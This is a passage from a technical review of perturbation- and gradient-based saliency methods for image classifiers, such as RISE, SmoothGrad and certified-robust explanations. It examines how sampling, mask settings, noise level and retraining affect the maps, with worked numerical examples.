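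The count of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set it at the peak of the histogram of distances, so many images were bound to fall on the wrong side. They checked by eye that it gave good results, but its value is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state the scale of the maps. The maps can't have had values from 0 to 1, because two 224 × 224 maps on that scale can be at most 224 apart.

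Brunke and colleagues' results show only that 32,768 masks weren't enough for the failing maps to meet the threshold. They also describe these maps as not converging, but an average of independent scores between 0 and 1 always converges eventually. Their advice not to use such methods in practice goes further than this evidence supports.

Brunke and colleagues' best example is a photograph of several goldfish. With a keep probability of 0.5, the three maps never came close to agreeing. With 0.1, the maps met the threshold, but only near the end of the 32,768 masks. They suggest that when half the image is shown, at least one fish is almost always visible, so nearly every masked image gets a high score.

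The variance formula supports this explanation. Suppose three cells matter and the score is either 0.9 or 0.1, as in the earlier four-cell example. The contrast is the difference between the expected value of a cell that matters and that of one that doesn't, and the error is for an irrelevant cell with 4,000 binary masks:

| Condition for a high score | Keep probability | Contrast | Error | Contrast ÷ error |
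|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three is visible | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 7 |
| At least one of the three is visible | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.023 | 25 |
| All three are visible | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 15 |
| All three are visible | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 1.5 |

When any one fish is enough for the model, lowering the keep probability increases the contrast much more than it increases the error, so the same clarity takes about a twelfth as many masks. When the model needs all three parts at once, the lower probability requires about 100 times as many masks, because a mask that shows only a tenth of the image hardly ever reveals all three. The keep probability that needs the fewest masks therefore depends on the image, and changing it also changes what the map measures.

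Agreement between runs is a poor guide to choosing the keep probability. In Sakowicz's tests, maps on a 7 × 7 grid agreed slightly better at a keep probability of 0.5 than at 0.25, with SSIMs of 0.9993 and 0.9981. If every cell stayed visible, all runs would agree perfectly, but the map would be blank.

### Getting more from each model run

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledged that RISE needs a lot of computation and left smarter sampling of fewer masks to future work. The easiest way to reduce this computation is to correct for coverage. In the example with a mean score of 0.5, dividing by each pixel's own count gives the same error with about a quarter of the masks.

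At a keep probability of 0.5, another way is to use masks in opposite pairs, where the second shows exactly what the first hides. Each pixel's mask values then add up to exactly half the number of masks, even if the masks have soft edges. For binary masks, this gives an irrelevant pixel the same error as dividing its summed score by the number of masks that show it.

Sakowicz replaces masks that hide or show the whole image, because they can't distinguish between pixels. On a 4 × 4 grid with a keep probability of 0.125, about 12% of masks hide everything, and replacing them made maps settle faster at first. It also raises the average visible share of the image from 12.5% to about 14%, which slightly changes the effective keep probability. With the original 7 × 7 grid and a keep probability of 0.5, such masks are so rare that replacing them doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

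Lower numerical precision makes each map faster to compute without reducing the number of masks. Sakowicz tested this on 500 images with the polygon variant of RISE, using 3,000 masks per map. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers nearly halved the running time. The rank correlation with the full-precision maps was above 0.999, and the spread between seeds stayed at 0.027. Deletion and insertion scores changed by about 0.5% on average, but one changed by 25%, so full precision is safer when results depend on only a few images. The time saved was important for comparing RISE with the polygon variant on ImageNet, which took 2.4 billion runs of ResNet50.

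A different approach changes what the method estimates. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) builds on Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. The total Sobol index of cell $j$ is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other cell is fixed:

$$T_j=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid \text{all cells except } j)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

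A standard way to estimate it is to score a random mask, redraw only cell $j$, and score the mask again. Half the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over many masks, estimates the numerator of the fraction. If the cell has no effect, the two scores are always identical, so its estimate is exactly zero for any number of masks. RISE instead gives such a cell a nonzero value that varies from run to run.

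This precision requires many runs, because each starting mask needs one run for itself and one for every cell. On a 7 × 7 grid that is 50 runs, so 4,000 runs allow only 80 starting masks. The background is clean, but the value of an important cell depends on just 80 comparisons, whereas RISE uses all 4,000 scores for every cell. The index also has no sign, so a cell that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

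## How much do noise level and mask design change the map?

More samples make maps from different seeds agree, but they don't remove the differences between noise levels or mask designs.

### Noise levels from 0.1 to 0.3

*SAM* compared SmoothGrad maps at a noise level of 0.2 with maps of the same images at 0.1 and 0.3. The maps changed more for the ordinary networks than for the adversarially trained ones. For GoogLeNet, adversarial training made the average rank correlation between maps at different noise levels 2.5 times as high. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary GoogLeNet's average was at most 0.4, so its maps agreed only weakly on which pixels matter most.

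Part of this disagreement is probably sampling error. The researchers kept SmoothGrad's default of 50 copies, and by the earlier estimate, two 50-copy maps of GoogLeNet at the same noise level would have an SSIM of only about 0.52. Repeating the comparison with 800 copies would largely separate the effect of noise level from sampling error.

In the image where the two ResNet50s differed most, the ordinary network's map became noisier as $\sigma$ increased, although adding more noise should remove fast variation. Sampling error could also explain this. If stronger noise shrinks a pixel's average gradient more than it shrinks the spread around that average, averaging 50 copies leaves a larger relative error.

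The noise level $\sigma$ sets the scale of variation that the map shows, so two maps made with different values of $\sigma$ can both be correct. *SAM*, by contrast, starts from the idea that $\sigma$ ideally shouldn't change the map. A reader can't interpret either map without knowing its noise level.

Changing the noise level can also change the sign of a pixel's value, which matters to anyone who reads negative values as evidence against the class. Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad maps of ResNet50 at noise levels of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and mark the pixels whose sign differs from the map at 0.5. Their scale runs up to the strongest noise they consider usable, so 0.5 isn't half the pixel range. They don't report how many pixels changed sign, and a pixel with an average near zero can also change sign through sampling error.

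For SmoothGrad-Squared, they measured the effect of $\sigma$ on 1,000 ImageNet images. If $e_\sigma$ is the map at noise level $\sigma$, their measure is

$$\text{inconsistency}=1-\mathbb E_\sigma\big[\cos(e_0,e_\sigma)\big],$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two maps and $\sigma$ is drawn evenly from 0 to 1 on their scale. The result is 0 if noise never changes the pattern of the map. It had no clear correlation with how uncertain the classifier was, so a confident prediction is no guarantee that the map will be insensitive to $\sigma$.

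They also recorded the noise level at which each pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared value was highest. In two example photographs, the values for an animal's nose or eye peaked at stronger noise than those for the rest of its head. Using a single noise level can therefore emphasise one part of an object over another.

### Two pixels that change places

Mehrpanah and colleagues also offer a proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can rank two pixels in opposite orders at two noise levels. They assume that both pixels contribute equally in total, but that each contributes through a single wave with its own frequency. They also rely on their band-pass formula for squared gradients. If pixel $j$ has the faster wave, it ranks higher under weak noise and lower under strong noise. Setting their two expressions equal gives the noise level at which the pixels change places:

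$$\sigma^2=\frac{\ln(k_j/k_i)}{k_j^2-k_i^2}.$$

The formula for squared gradients is the one that fails when the gradient varies between noisy copies, so the proof needs checking on an example. Take the invented score

$$f=\sin\big(5(x_A-0.5)\big)+\sin\big(10(x_B-0.5)\big),$$

with both pixels at a brightness of 0.5:

| Noise $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad, A and B | Squared, by their formula, A and B | Squared, computed directly, A and B |
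|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 and 10.0 | 25 and 100 | 25 and 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 and 6.1 | 15.2 and 13.5 | 20.1 and 56.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 and 1.4 | 3.4 and 0.03 | 14.2 and 50.0 |

Plain SmoothGrad reverses the order at a noise level of about 0.14. The paper's formula predicts that the squared version reverses it at 0.096, but direct calculation shows that B stays ahead at every noise level. The proof therefore fails for the squared version, although the same idea works for plain SmoothGrad.

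The conclusion is still true, because a different score makes SmoothGrad-Squared reverse the order:

$$g=x_A+0.5\cos\big(4(x_B-0.5)\big).$$

Pixel A always has a slope of 1, so its squared value is 1 at any noise level. Pixel B, again at a brightness of 0.5, sits at the top of a hill where the slope is zero, but noise moves it onto the slopes on either side. Its squared value is $2(1-e^{-32\sigma^2})$, which is 0.55 at $\sigma$ = 0.1 and 1.44 at $\sigma$ = 0.2. Pixel A therefore ranks first at the low end of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, and pixel B ranks first at the high end. These examples show that reversals are possible, but not how common they are in a trained network.

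### How large should a grid cell be?

Petsiuk and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid with a keep probability of 0.5 and didn't report a comparison with other values. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the name RISE for a version with a 6 × 6 grid, a keep probability of 0.1 and 6,000 masks. On average, these masks show 3.6 of 36 cells, compared with 24.5 of 49 in the original.

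A coarser mask grid makes the map blurrier. If the score depended on a single pixel, the blob around it would be about 50 pixels wide on a 7 × 7 grid. If the masks were made the same way, it would be roughly 100 pixels wide on a 4 × 4 grid and 20 on a 16 × 16 grid.

Smaller cells give a sharper map but a weaker signal. Suppose an object fills exactly one cell, and the score is 0.9 when the object is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. At a keep probability of 0.5, the object's cell scores 0.40 higher than an irrelevant cell. Now halve the width of the cells, so that the object fills four of them. The gap depends on how the model uses the object's parts:

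| What the model needs | Gap between an object cell and an irrelevant cell |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four parts | 0.05 |
| All four parts | 0.05 |
| Each visible part adds 0.2 to the score | 0.10 |

The object matters as much as before, but each of its cells now stands out only a quarter or an eighth as much. Adding more masks doesn't recover this loss, even if the number of masks is unlimited.

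Brunke and colleagues tested grids with 3, 4, 5 and 7 cells per side on ResNet50, using two photographs of dogs. Finer grids gave more distinct peaks, centred on the individual dogs. As the grid became finer, maps from different runs agreed less for one photograph and more for the other. They found no sign of a link between the best grid and object size. They judged the maps' content by eye and gave no similarity scores between maps from different grids, so this is weak evidence about the typical size of the effect.

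*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) also reports that finer grids tend to give more precise maps when an image contains several instances of an object. This fits the blur calculation, because two objects closer together than the width of a blob merge into one in the map.

Vision transformers divide an image into a grid of patches. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, one transformer uses patches of 4 × 4 pixels on 64 × 64 images, so a cell of an 8 × 8 mask grid is about the size of four patches. RISE had a deletion score of about 0.1 on this transformer and on the study's other three networks, so it can work well on both kinds of architecture.

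Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a deletion score for RISE of 0.174 on ResNet50 and 0.298 on the transformer ViT-B/16. They don't report results for other mask settings, so the difference could come from the masks or the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* says that transformer variants of RISE still need systematic validation, and recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks.

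### The keep probability favours one kind of evidence

Return to an image with four cells, where the score is 0.9 if a condition holds and 0.1 otherwise. In one model, seeing either A or B is enough for the high score. In another, both must be visible. If each cell is visible with probability $p$, the gaps between A's exact RISE value and that of an irrelevant cell are

$$\text{either: } 0.8(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{both: } 0.8\,p(1-p).$$

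| Keep probability | Gap if either A or B is enough | Gap if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

When either cell alone is enough, a high keep probability hides A's importance for the same reason as in the goldfish example. When both cells are needed, A makes a difference only if B is visible, so A's gap is the same at keep probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

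An image can contain both kinds of evidence. Suppose the score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.4 if A or B is visible, and rises by another 0.4 if C and D are both visible. At $p$ = 0.2, A and B stand out four times as much as C and D. At $p$ = 0.5, all four are equal. At $p$ = 0.8, C and D stand out four times as much as A and B. All three maps are exact and use the same model and image, so only $p$ accounts for the differences.

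A low keep probability therefore favours features that are enough on their own, and a high one favours features that the model needs in combination. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* uses a keep probability of 0.1, which would make the first kind stand out nine times as much as the second in this example.

Brunke and colleagues combined five keep probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 with grids of 5, 7, 9 and 11 cells per side, and ran each combination three times on their goldfish photograph. They show only the maps that met their threshold for agreement between runs, which excludes every map with a keep probability of 0.5 or more. The maps they show differ visibly. The test covers only one image and leaves out the comparison between low and high probabilities, where the four-cell example predicts the largest change.

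### What replaces the hidden pixels?

RISE sets hidden pixels to zero, which usually makes them a dull grey rather than black. The standard preprocessing for ResNet50 subtracts ImageNet's average colour, so a pixel set to zero after this step has that colour. Multiplying the image by the mask before preprocessing makes the hidden pixels black instead, which changes the map.

To allow any fill image $a$, Brunke and colleagues run the model on

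$$x\odot M+a\odot(1-M).$$

A simple model shows why the choice of $a$ matters. Suppose the score contains $w\,x_j$, the brightness of cell $j$ multiplied by a weight, and the cell doesn't affect the score in any other way. Its exact RISE value then differs from the average masked score by

$$(1-p)\,w\,(x_j-a_j).$$

Suppose a cell has a brightness of 0.5, a weight of 1 and a keep probability of 0.5. With a black fill, its value is 0.25 above the average, so it counts for the class. With a grey fill of 0.5, its value equals the average. With a white fill, it is 0.25 below the average and counts against the class. Hiding a region can only reveal its importance if the fill differs from the region in a way that the model responds to.

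A blurred fill removes fine detail but keeps colour and coarse shape. If a classifier recognises an object by its colour, blurring the object may hardly change the score. Brunke and colleagues want the classifier to give the class a probability near zero when it sees only the fill image. They found that a blur with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 could leave the probability far higher, so they used 10.

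They compared this blur with fills of black, grey, white and the preprocessing zero, using 16,384 masks and only images whose maps had met their threshold. In one of their four examples, the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the highlight moved from a bird's left wing to its feet. They conclude that RISE depends heavily on the fill. The examples show that the fill can change a map greatly, but the researchers picked images where the maps differed and don't report how common such images are.

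Masking can also produce images so unlike photographs that the model gives them all nearly the same score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes cases in which RISE produced almost the same map for every image, which was the average of the masks. As in the earlier example of a model with a constant score, such a map shows only sampling error. Reusing the same masks for many images therefore repeats the same accidental pattern.

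The fill also affects the tests used to judge maps. In the deletion tests of *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, changing the fill from zero to blur reversed the ranking of the network families. Brunke and colleagues found that the same kind of change reversed the ranking of RISE and Grad-CAM on some individual images.

### Measurements from patches and superpixels

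The closest evidence on how region size affects maps across a large set of images comes from sliding-window occlusion. This method uses no randomness, so any difference between two of its maps comes from the settings. *SAM* compared maps made with a 29-pixel-wide patch to maps made with patches 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels wide. It also compared a width of 53 pixels to widths of 52 and 54. The patch always moved 3 pixels at a time.

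| Network | Average SSIM, widths from 5 to 53 | Average SSIM, widths from 52 to 54 |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.69 | 0.99 |

As with LIME, adversarial training gave no consistent advantage when the changes were large, and for ResNet50 the similarity was lower.

The insertion scores of single images also changed with patch size. For the ordinary ResNet50, the average standard deviation was 0.149 across the wide range of patch sizes, around a mean of 0.485. That is more than three times the 0.042 for LIME with different seeds. When patch width changed by one pixel, the standard deviation was only 0.023.

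A test with a tennis ball on a plain background helps explain the large changes. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because the network still recognised the ball from the visible part. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. The right patch size therefore depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know.

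RISE also has the second problem, because larger cells spread the importance of a small object over a wider area. The first problem should be less severe, because RISE hides many cells at once. The signal may be weak, as in the example with four parts, but it isn't exactly zero.

As noted earlier, changing the number of superpixels in LIME affected average insertion scores 130 times as much as changing the seed. That ratio overstates the difference for a single image. If the seed's effects on different images are independent, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42. The ratio for a typical single image could then be as low as about 3.

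The closest measurement of the fill value's effect comes from Meaningful Perturbation, which replaces pixels with a blurred copy of the image. Changing the blur radius moved the average insertion score 16.6 times as much as changing the seed. By the same calculation, that isn't enough to show that the blur matters more than the seed for a single image. A larger radius made the maps of the ordinary ResNet50 more scattered, but made those of the adversarially trained version smoother and more concentrated.

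These numbers don't apply directly to RISE. Superpixels follow the edges in a photograph, so changing their number also changes their shapes, whereas RISE's cells ignore image content. RISE also blends its cells and shifts them from mask to mask, so a small change in cell size should matter less than it does with hard-edged patches. Measuring the effect of RISE's own settings would require comparing maps of the same images across different grids, fill values and keep probabilities, with enough masks to make the sampling error small.

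## Do smoothed maps hold up when the model is retrained or the image is altered?

Retraining the network or slightly altering the image can change a map, even with fixed settings and plenty of samples. SmoothGrad makes the maps of separately trained networks more alike, but they still differ a lot. Most of the evidence comes from *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, in which Zhuorui Ye and Farzan Farnia prove two limits on SmoothGrad's behaviour and compare maps from pairs of networks.

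### Stability error and fidelity error

Ye and Farnia measure each map against a reference, the average map over all training sets of the same size and all the random choices made during training. Let $d(S,x)$ be the distance between this reference and the map of image $x$ from a network trained on the set $S$. The stability error is

$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}}=\sup_{S,S',x}\mathbb E\big[d(S,x)-d(S',x)\big],$$

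where $S$ and $S'$ differ in one training image, the average runs over the random choices in training, and "sup" picks the worst case.

The stability error leaves out much of what people usually mean by stability. If a map depended only on the network's random starting weights, the two average distances would be equal and the stability error would be zero, even though every training run gave a different map. Woerl and colleagues found large differences of this kind between training runs. A small stability error guarantees that maps of new images are, on average, not much farther from the reference than maps of the training images, but both distances can still be large.

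If $U$ is the upper limit that Ye and Farnia prove for the raw gradient map, their limit for SmoothGrad is

$$U\left(\frac{A}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c+1)}.$$

The constant $A$ depends on the size of the network's weights, $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights change, and $c$ sets the maximum training step size, which is $c/t$ at step $t$. The improvement would be a factor of $1/\sigma$, as the paper's introduction describes it, only if $\beta c=0$. If $\beta c=1$, doubling the noise divides the limit by only 1.41. If $\beta c=9$, doubling the noise lowers the limit by 7%, and halving the limit takes about 1,000 times as much noise.

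SmoothGrad's limit is lower than the raw gradient's only when $\sigma$ is larger than $A$. For a network of $k$ layers whose weight matrices all have a norm of at most 1, $A$ is $1/(k-1)$. With 11 layers, $\sigma$ has to exceed 0.1 for SmoothGrad to have the lower limit.

Ye and Farnia's theorems don't directly cover the networks in their experiments. The proofs assume a plain chain of layers, and the proof for the raw gradient also needs activation functions without kinks, which excludes ReLU. They trained ResNets, which have shortcuts and ReLU units, with a different step-size schedule from the one in the proofs. For SmoothGrad, they also rescale any noisy copy that is too large, which the usual method doesn't do.

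The fidelity error is the worst-case average distance between a network's smoothed and raw maps:

$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}}=\sup_{S,x}\mathbb E\big[\|\hat M(x)-M(x)\|\big]\le\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt m.$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\Lambda$ again depends on the weights. In the 11-layer example, $\Lambda$ is 10. No gradient in that network can be longer than 1, so two maps can never be more than 2 apart. For a 224 × 224 colour image at $\sigma=0.15$, the formula gives a limit of 582. The limit drops below 2 only when $\sigma$ is less than about 0.0005, so at practical noise levels it doesn't narrow the range of possible distances between maps.

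The formula also fails for ReLU networks, even at tiny noise levels. For example, $|x|$ has a slope of 1 just above zero, but SmoothGrad gives a value close to 0 if the input is near enough to the kink. The fidelity error is then about 1, however small $\sigma$ is.

Ye and Farnia describe the two results as a trade-off because one upper limit falls as $\sigma$ increases while the other rises. But an upper limit can rise without the error itself rising. If the model's output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, for example, the fidelity error is zero at every noise level. Proving a trade-off would require a lower limit on at least one of the errors, showing that more stability must reduce fidelity. Without one, the case for a trade-off depends on the experiments.

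### Maps from separately trained networks

Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images each, because retraining a network for every changed training image would take too long. They compared the two networks' maps of 512 test images, using noise at 15% of the pixel range and 100 noisy copies per map. They also compared pretrained networks that differed in training recipe or architecture, including Swin-T (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a newer convolutional network).

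The overlap score compares the 500 most salient pixels of each map. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either set.

| Networks compared | Method | SSIM, raw | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50s, separate training sets | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50s, separate training sets | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
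| ResNet50s, separate training sets | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| ResNet50s, different recipes | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | Gradient | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
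| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

In the first row, an overlap of 0.061 means the raw maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 5 by chance. Smoothing nearly doubles the number of shared pixels, to about 109, but almost four in five of the top pixels still differ.

Most of the remaining difference between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps must come from the networks rather than from sampling error. By the earlier estimate for ResNet50, two maps of the same network, each averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, would have an SSIM of about 0.82, compared with 0.227 for maps of two different networks.

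Smoothing increased the overlap in all 16 comparisons in the paper's main table. SSIM rose in 13, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The exceptions are Grad-CAM on the two training sets and both comparisons of Swin-T with ConvNeXt-T. Ye and Farnia say SSIM fell for Grad-CAM because smoothing sometimes changed one network's map a lot and the other's hardly at all.

They attribute Grad-CAM's high SSIM to its large, blocky highlights. Another likely reason is that they displayed each Grad-CAM map as a coloured layer over the photograph. If they computed SSIM on these overlays, the shared photograph would raise the score whatever the maps showed. The overlap of 0.110 suggests that the two networks' Grad-CAM maps agreed much less than an SSIM of 0.872 implies.

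Each row compares only one pair of networks, so small differences such as 0.872 against 0.846 could easily change with another pair. The consistent rise in overlap is stronger evidence.

### Did the maps agree more, or just shrink?

Ye and Farnia also plotted the two errors against the noise level $\sigma$, for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. As $\sigma$ increased, the distance between the two networks' maps steadily fell and the distance between smoothed and raw maps steadily rose. This looks like direct evidence for the trade-off.

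However, their formulas measure the distance between the maps directly, and the paper mentions no step that first puts the maps on the same scale. SmoothGrad averages signed derivatives that partly cancel, so its values tend to be smaller than those in the raw map. Suppose smoothing only multiplied every map by 0.4. The distance between the two networks' maps would fall by 60%, and the fidelity error would rise from zero to 60% of the raw map's length. The two curves would show a trade-off, even though every heatmap scaled to its own largest value would look the same as before.

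Shrinkage also affects an experiment in the appendix with ten networks, each trained on a different part of ImageNet. As the noise rose from zero to 30% of the input's range, the maps varied less across networks and moved further from the raw maps. Dividing every map by its length before measuring distances would show how much of both changes is due to shrinkage.

SSIM and overlap are better evidence than the unscaled distance. Overlap uses only the ranking of the pixels, and, judging by their SSIM settings, Ye and Farnia compared greyscale pictures with a fixed brightness range. They report that $\sigma$ must be chosen properly to get the most agreement on these two measures, whereas the unscaled distance kept falling as the noise grew.

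It is also unclear which version of SmoothGrad they tested. They computed the maps with the PAIR library, which squares the gradients by default, and don't say whether they turned this off. The theorems cover only the version that averages the signed gradients without squaring them.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

A small change $\delta$ to an image has different effects on the score and on the gradient. If the score is smooth enough, they are approximately

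$$S_c(x+\delta)\approx S_c(x)+\nabla S_c(x)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla S_c(x+\delta)\approx\nabla S_c(x)+H\delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives. An attacker can therefore look for a change that is perpendicular to the gradient, so the score hardly moves, but for which $H\delta$ is large. With 150,528 pixel values there are many directions to choose from. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angles for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the direction that changes the map fastest is roughly perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest.

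An attacker can choose what the saliency map of an altered image will look like. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made a change to an image that was hard to see and left the network's output almost unchanged. The altered image's map showed a line of text saying that the explanation was fake. They trace this vulnerability to the network's geometry and derive an upper limit on how much an attacker can change a map.

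Smoothing can help when the image is altered slightly. For the score with the fast wave, $x+0.01\sin(200x)$, changing the brightness by 0.016 can turn the gradient from 3 to −1, while the score changes by less than 0.02. With a noise level of 0.02, the SmoothGrad value is within 0.001 of 1 both before and after the change.

The guarantee is much weaker for a real image. The earlier limit says that a SmoothGrad map can move by at most $Ld/\sigma$ when the image changes by a length $d$. But if the score's slope never exceeds $L$, any two of its gradients are at most $2L$ apart, so the limit is useful only when $d$ is less than $2\sigma$. For pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma=0.15$, $2\sigma$ is 0.3, which is about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255 when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. The random change of 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used has a length of about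 12.

The guarantee also doesn't cover small camera movements. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 5% of the range, shifting the image by one pixel is a change of length 19, although a person would barely notice. The map should move with the object, so a fair test would shift the map back before comparing.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME are equivalent only with unlimited samples. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) reports that, in practice, methods that use only the model's scores for perturbed inputs give less consistent explanations than gradient-based methods when the input changes slightly. RISE also uses only scores, so it may have the same weakness, but this finding does not come from tests of RISE.

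### A guarantee for the most salient pixels

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) changes SmoothGrad so that it is possible to prove how many of the top pixels will stay at the top after any small alteration to the image. For each noisy copy of the image, Sparsified SmoothGrad assigns 1 to the pixel values with the largest absolute gradients, for example the top 10%, and 0 to the rest. It then averages over the copies, so a pixel's score is the share of copies in which it was in that top group.

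Call this share $h_i$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Levine and colleagues prove that changing the image by a length of at most $\rho$ moves $\Phi^{-1}(h_i)$ by at most $\rho/\sigma$. One pixel can therefore drop by $\rho/\sigma$ on this scale while another rises by the same amount, and pixel $i$ is sure to stay ahead of pixel $j$ if

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge h_j.$$

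With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.15$, a pixel that reaches the top 10% in 90% of copies will still rank above every pixel that does so in fewer than 81% of copies.

An overlap can be certified by ranking the pixels by $h$ and checking whether the pixel in place $i$ is sure to stay ahead of the one in place $2K-i$. If it is, at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels remain in the top $K$. This is immediate if the first $i$ pixels all stay. If one of them drops out, no pixel from place $2K-i$ or below can have overtaken it, so at most $K-i-1$ new pixels can have entered the top $K$, and more than $i$ of the old ones remain.

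The guarantee needs many samples because it has to hold for all pixel values at once. With $n$ pixel values, $q$ noisy copies and 95% confidence, each average could be off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/0.05)}{2q}}.$$

With the usual 50 copies, this is 0.395 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces it to 0.031. That takes about as many model runs as RISE used on ResNet50, and each run also needs a backward pass.

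Even with 8,192 copies, absolute or squared gradients scaled to a maximum of 1 gave no useful guarantee, probably because a few very large gradients squeeze all the others towards zero. A variant that keeps some of the differences between gradients gave almost no useful guarantee without a cap on the largest values, but capping the top 1% made its guarantee nearly as good as that of Sparsified SmoothGrad. A useful guarantee therefore requires a map that ignores most of the information about how large the gradients are.

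The guarantees cover only tiny alterations. Levine and colleagues computed them on ImageNet for $\rho=0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At this limit, an attacker could change only 58 of the 150,528 pixel values, each by one brightness level out of 255.

Under stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the variant with the cap held up much better than SmoothGrad and about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. A method can therefore be fairly robust in practice without a useful certificate. But the attacker computed each alteration on a separately trained copy of the network with smooth activations, and an attack on the network itself might have done more damage.

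Another possible defence is to make the classifier robust. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes from earlier studies that robust models also have more robust explanations, while ordinary models need smoothing to get the same result. Levine and colleagues found an exception on MNIST. Under an attack aimed at the map, a network adversarially trained for classification kept 58.5% of the map's top pixels, barely more than the ordinary network's 57.3%. When they changed the training to protect the map as well, the network kept more than 80%.

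### Guarantees from random masks

Random masks can also give guarantees about the prediction, though not about the map. Suppose a model sees only the most salient quarter of a photograph's patches. If those patches explain its prediction, revealing a few more shouldn't change it. But in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) describe a vision transformer that recognised a goldfish from the top quarter of the patches, then predicted an axolotl when one more patch was added.

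Their method, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the classifier $f$ with its average over randomly masked copies:

$$\tilde f(x)=\mathbb E_s\big[f(x\odot s)\big],$$

where each patch stays visible with probability $\lambda$. Adding a patch to the image makes a difference only if the mask $s$ leaves that patch visible, and even then no class probability can change by more than 1. So one extra patch changes $\tilde f$ by at most $\lambda$. If the leading class has probability $g_A$ and the runner-up $g_B$, the prediction can't change until someone has added more than

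$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda}$$

patches. With a lead of 0.9 and $\lambda=1/8$, this is 3.6, so any three patches are safe. The same formula covers removing unselected patches from the full image. Those guarantees usually reach further, because the classifier sees more of the image and has a larger lead.

The lead can't exceed 1, so $r$ is at most $1/(2\lambda)$, and guaranteeing even one patch requires $\lambda\le1/2$. Xue and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 64 patches. Even at $\lambda=1/8$, the guarantee covers at most four patches, or 6% of the image. When they searched for patches that would change the prediction, they often had to alter far more than the guarantee covers, sometimes up to half the image. The search may have missed some harmful combinations, but its results suggest that the guarantee is very cautious.

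Computing $\tilde f$ exactly takes only 64 model runs. Each patch has a fixed position on a circle, and each mask shows the patches inside a window covering a share $\lambda$ of the circle, so the masks aren't independent. Moving the window through 64 positions shows every patch equally often, which leaves no sampling error.

The greater drawback is lower accuracy. The guarantee applies to $\tilde f$, not to the original classifier, and $\tilde f$ has to classify photographs with most of their patches missing. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, especially for ResNet50, though it fell less for transformers.

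Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid this cost by asking how often the prediction survives instead of whether it always does. They add up to $r$ random patches to the selected ones, run the original classifier, and repeat. The share of runs with an unchanged prediction estimates the stability rate. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-\delta$, they need

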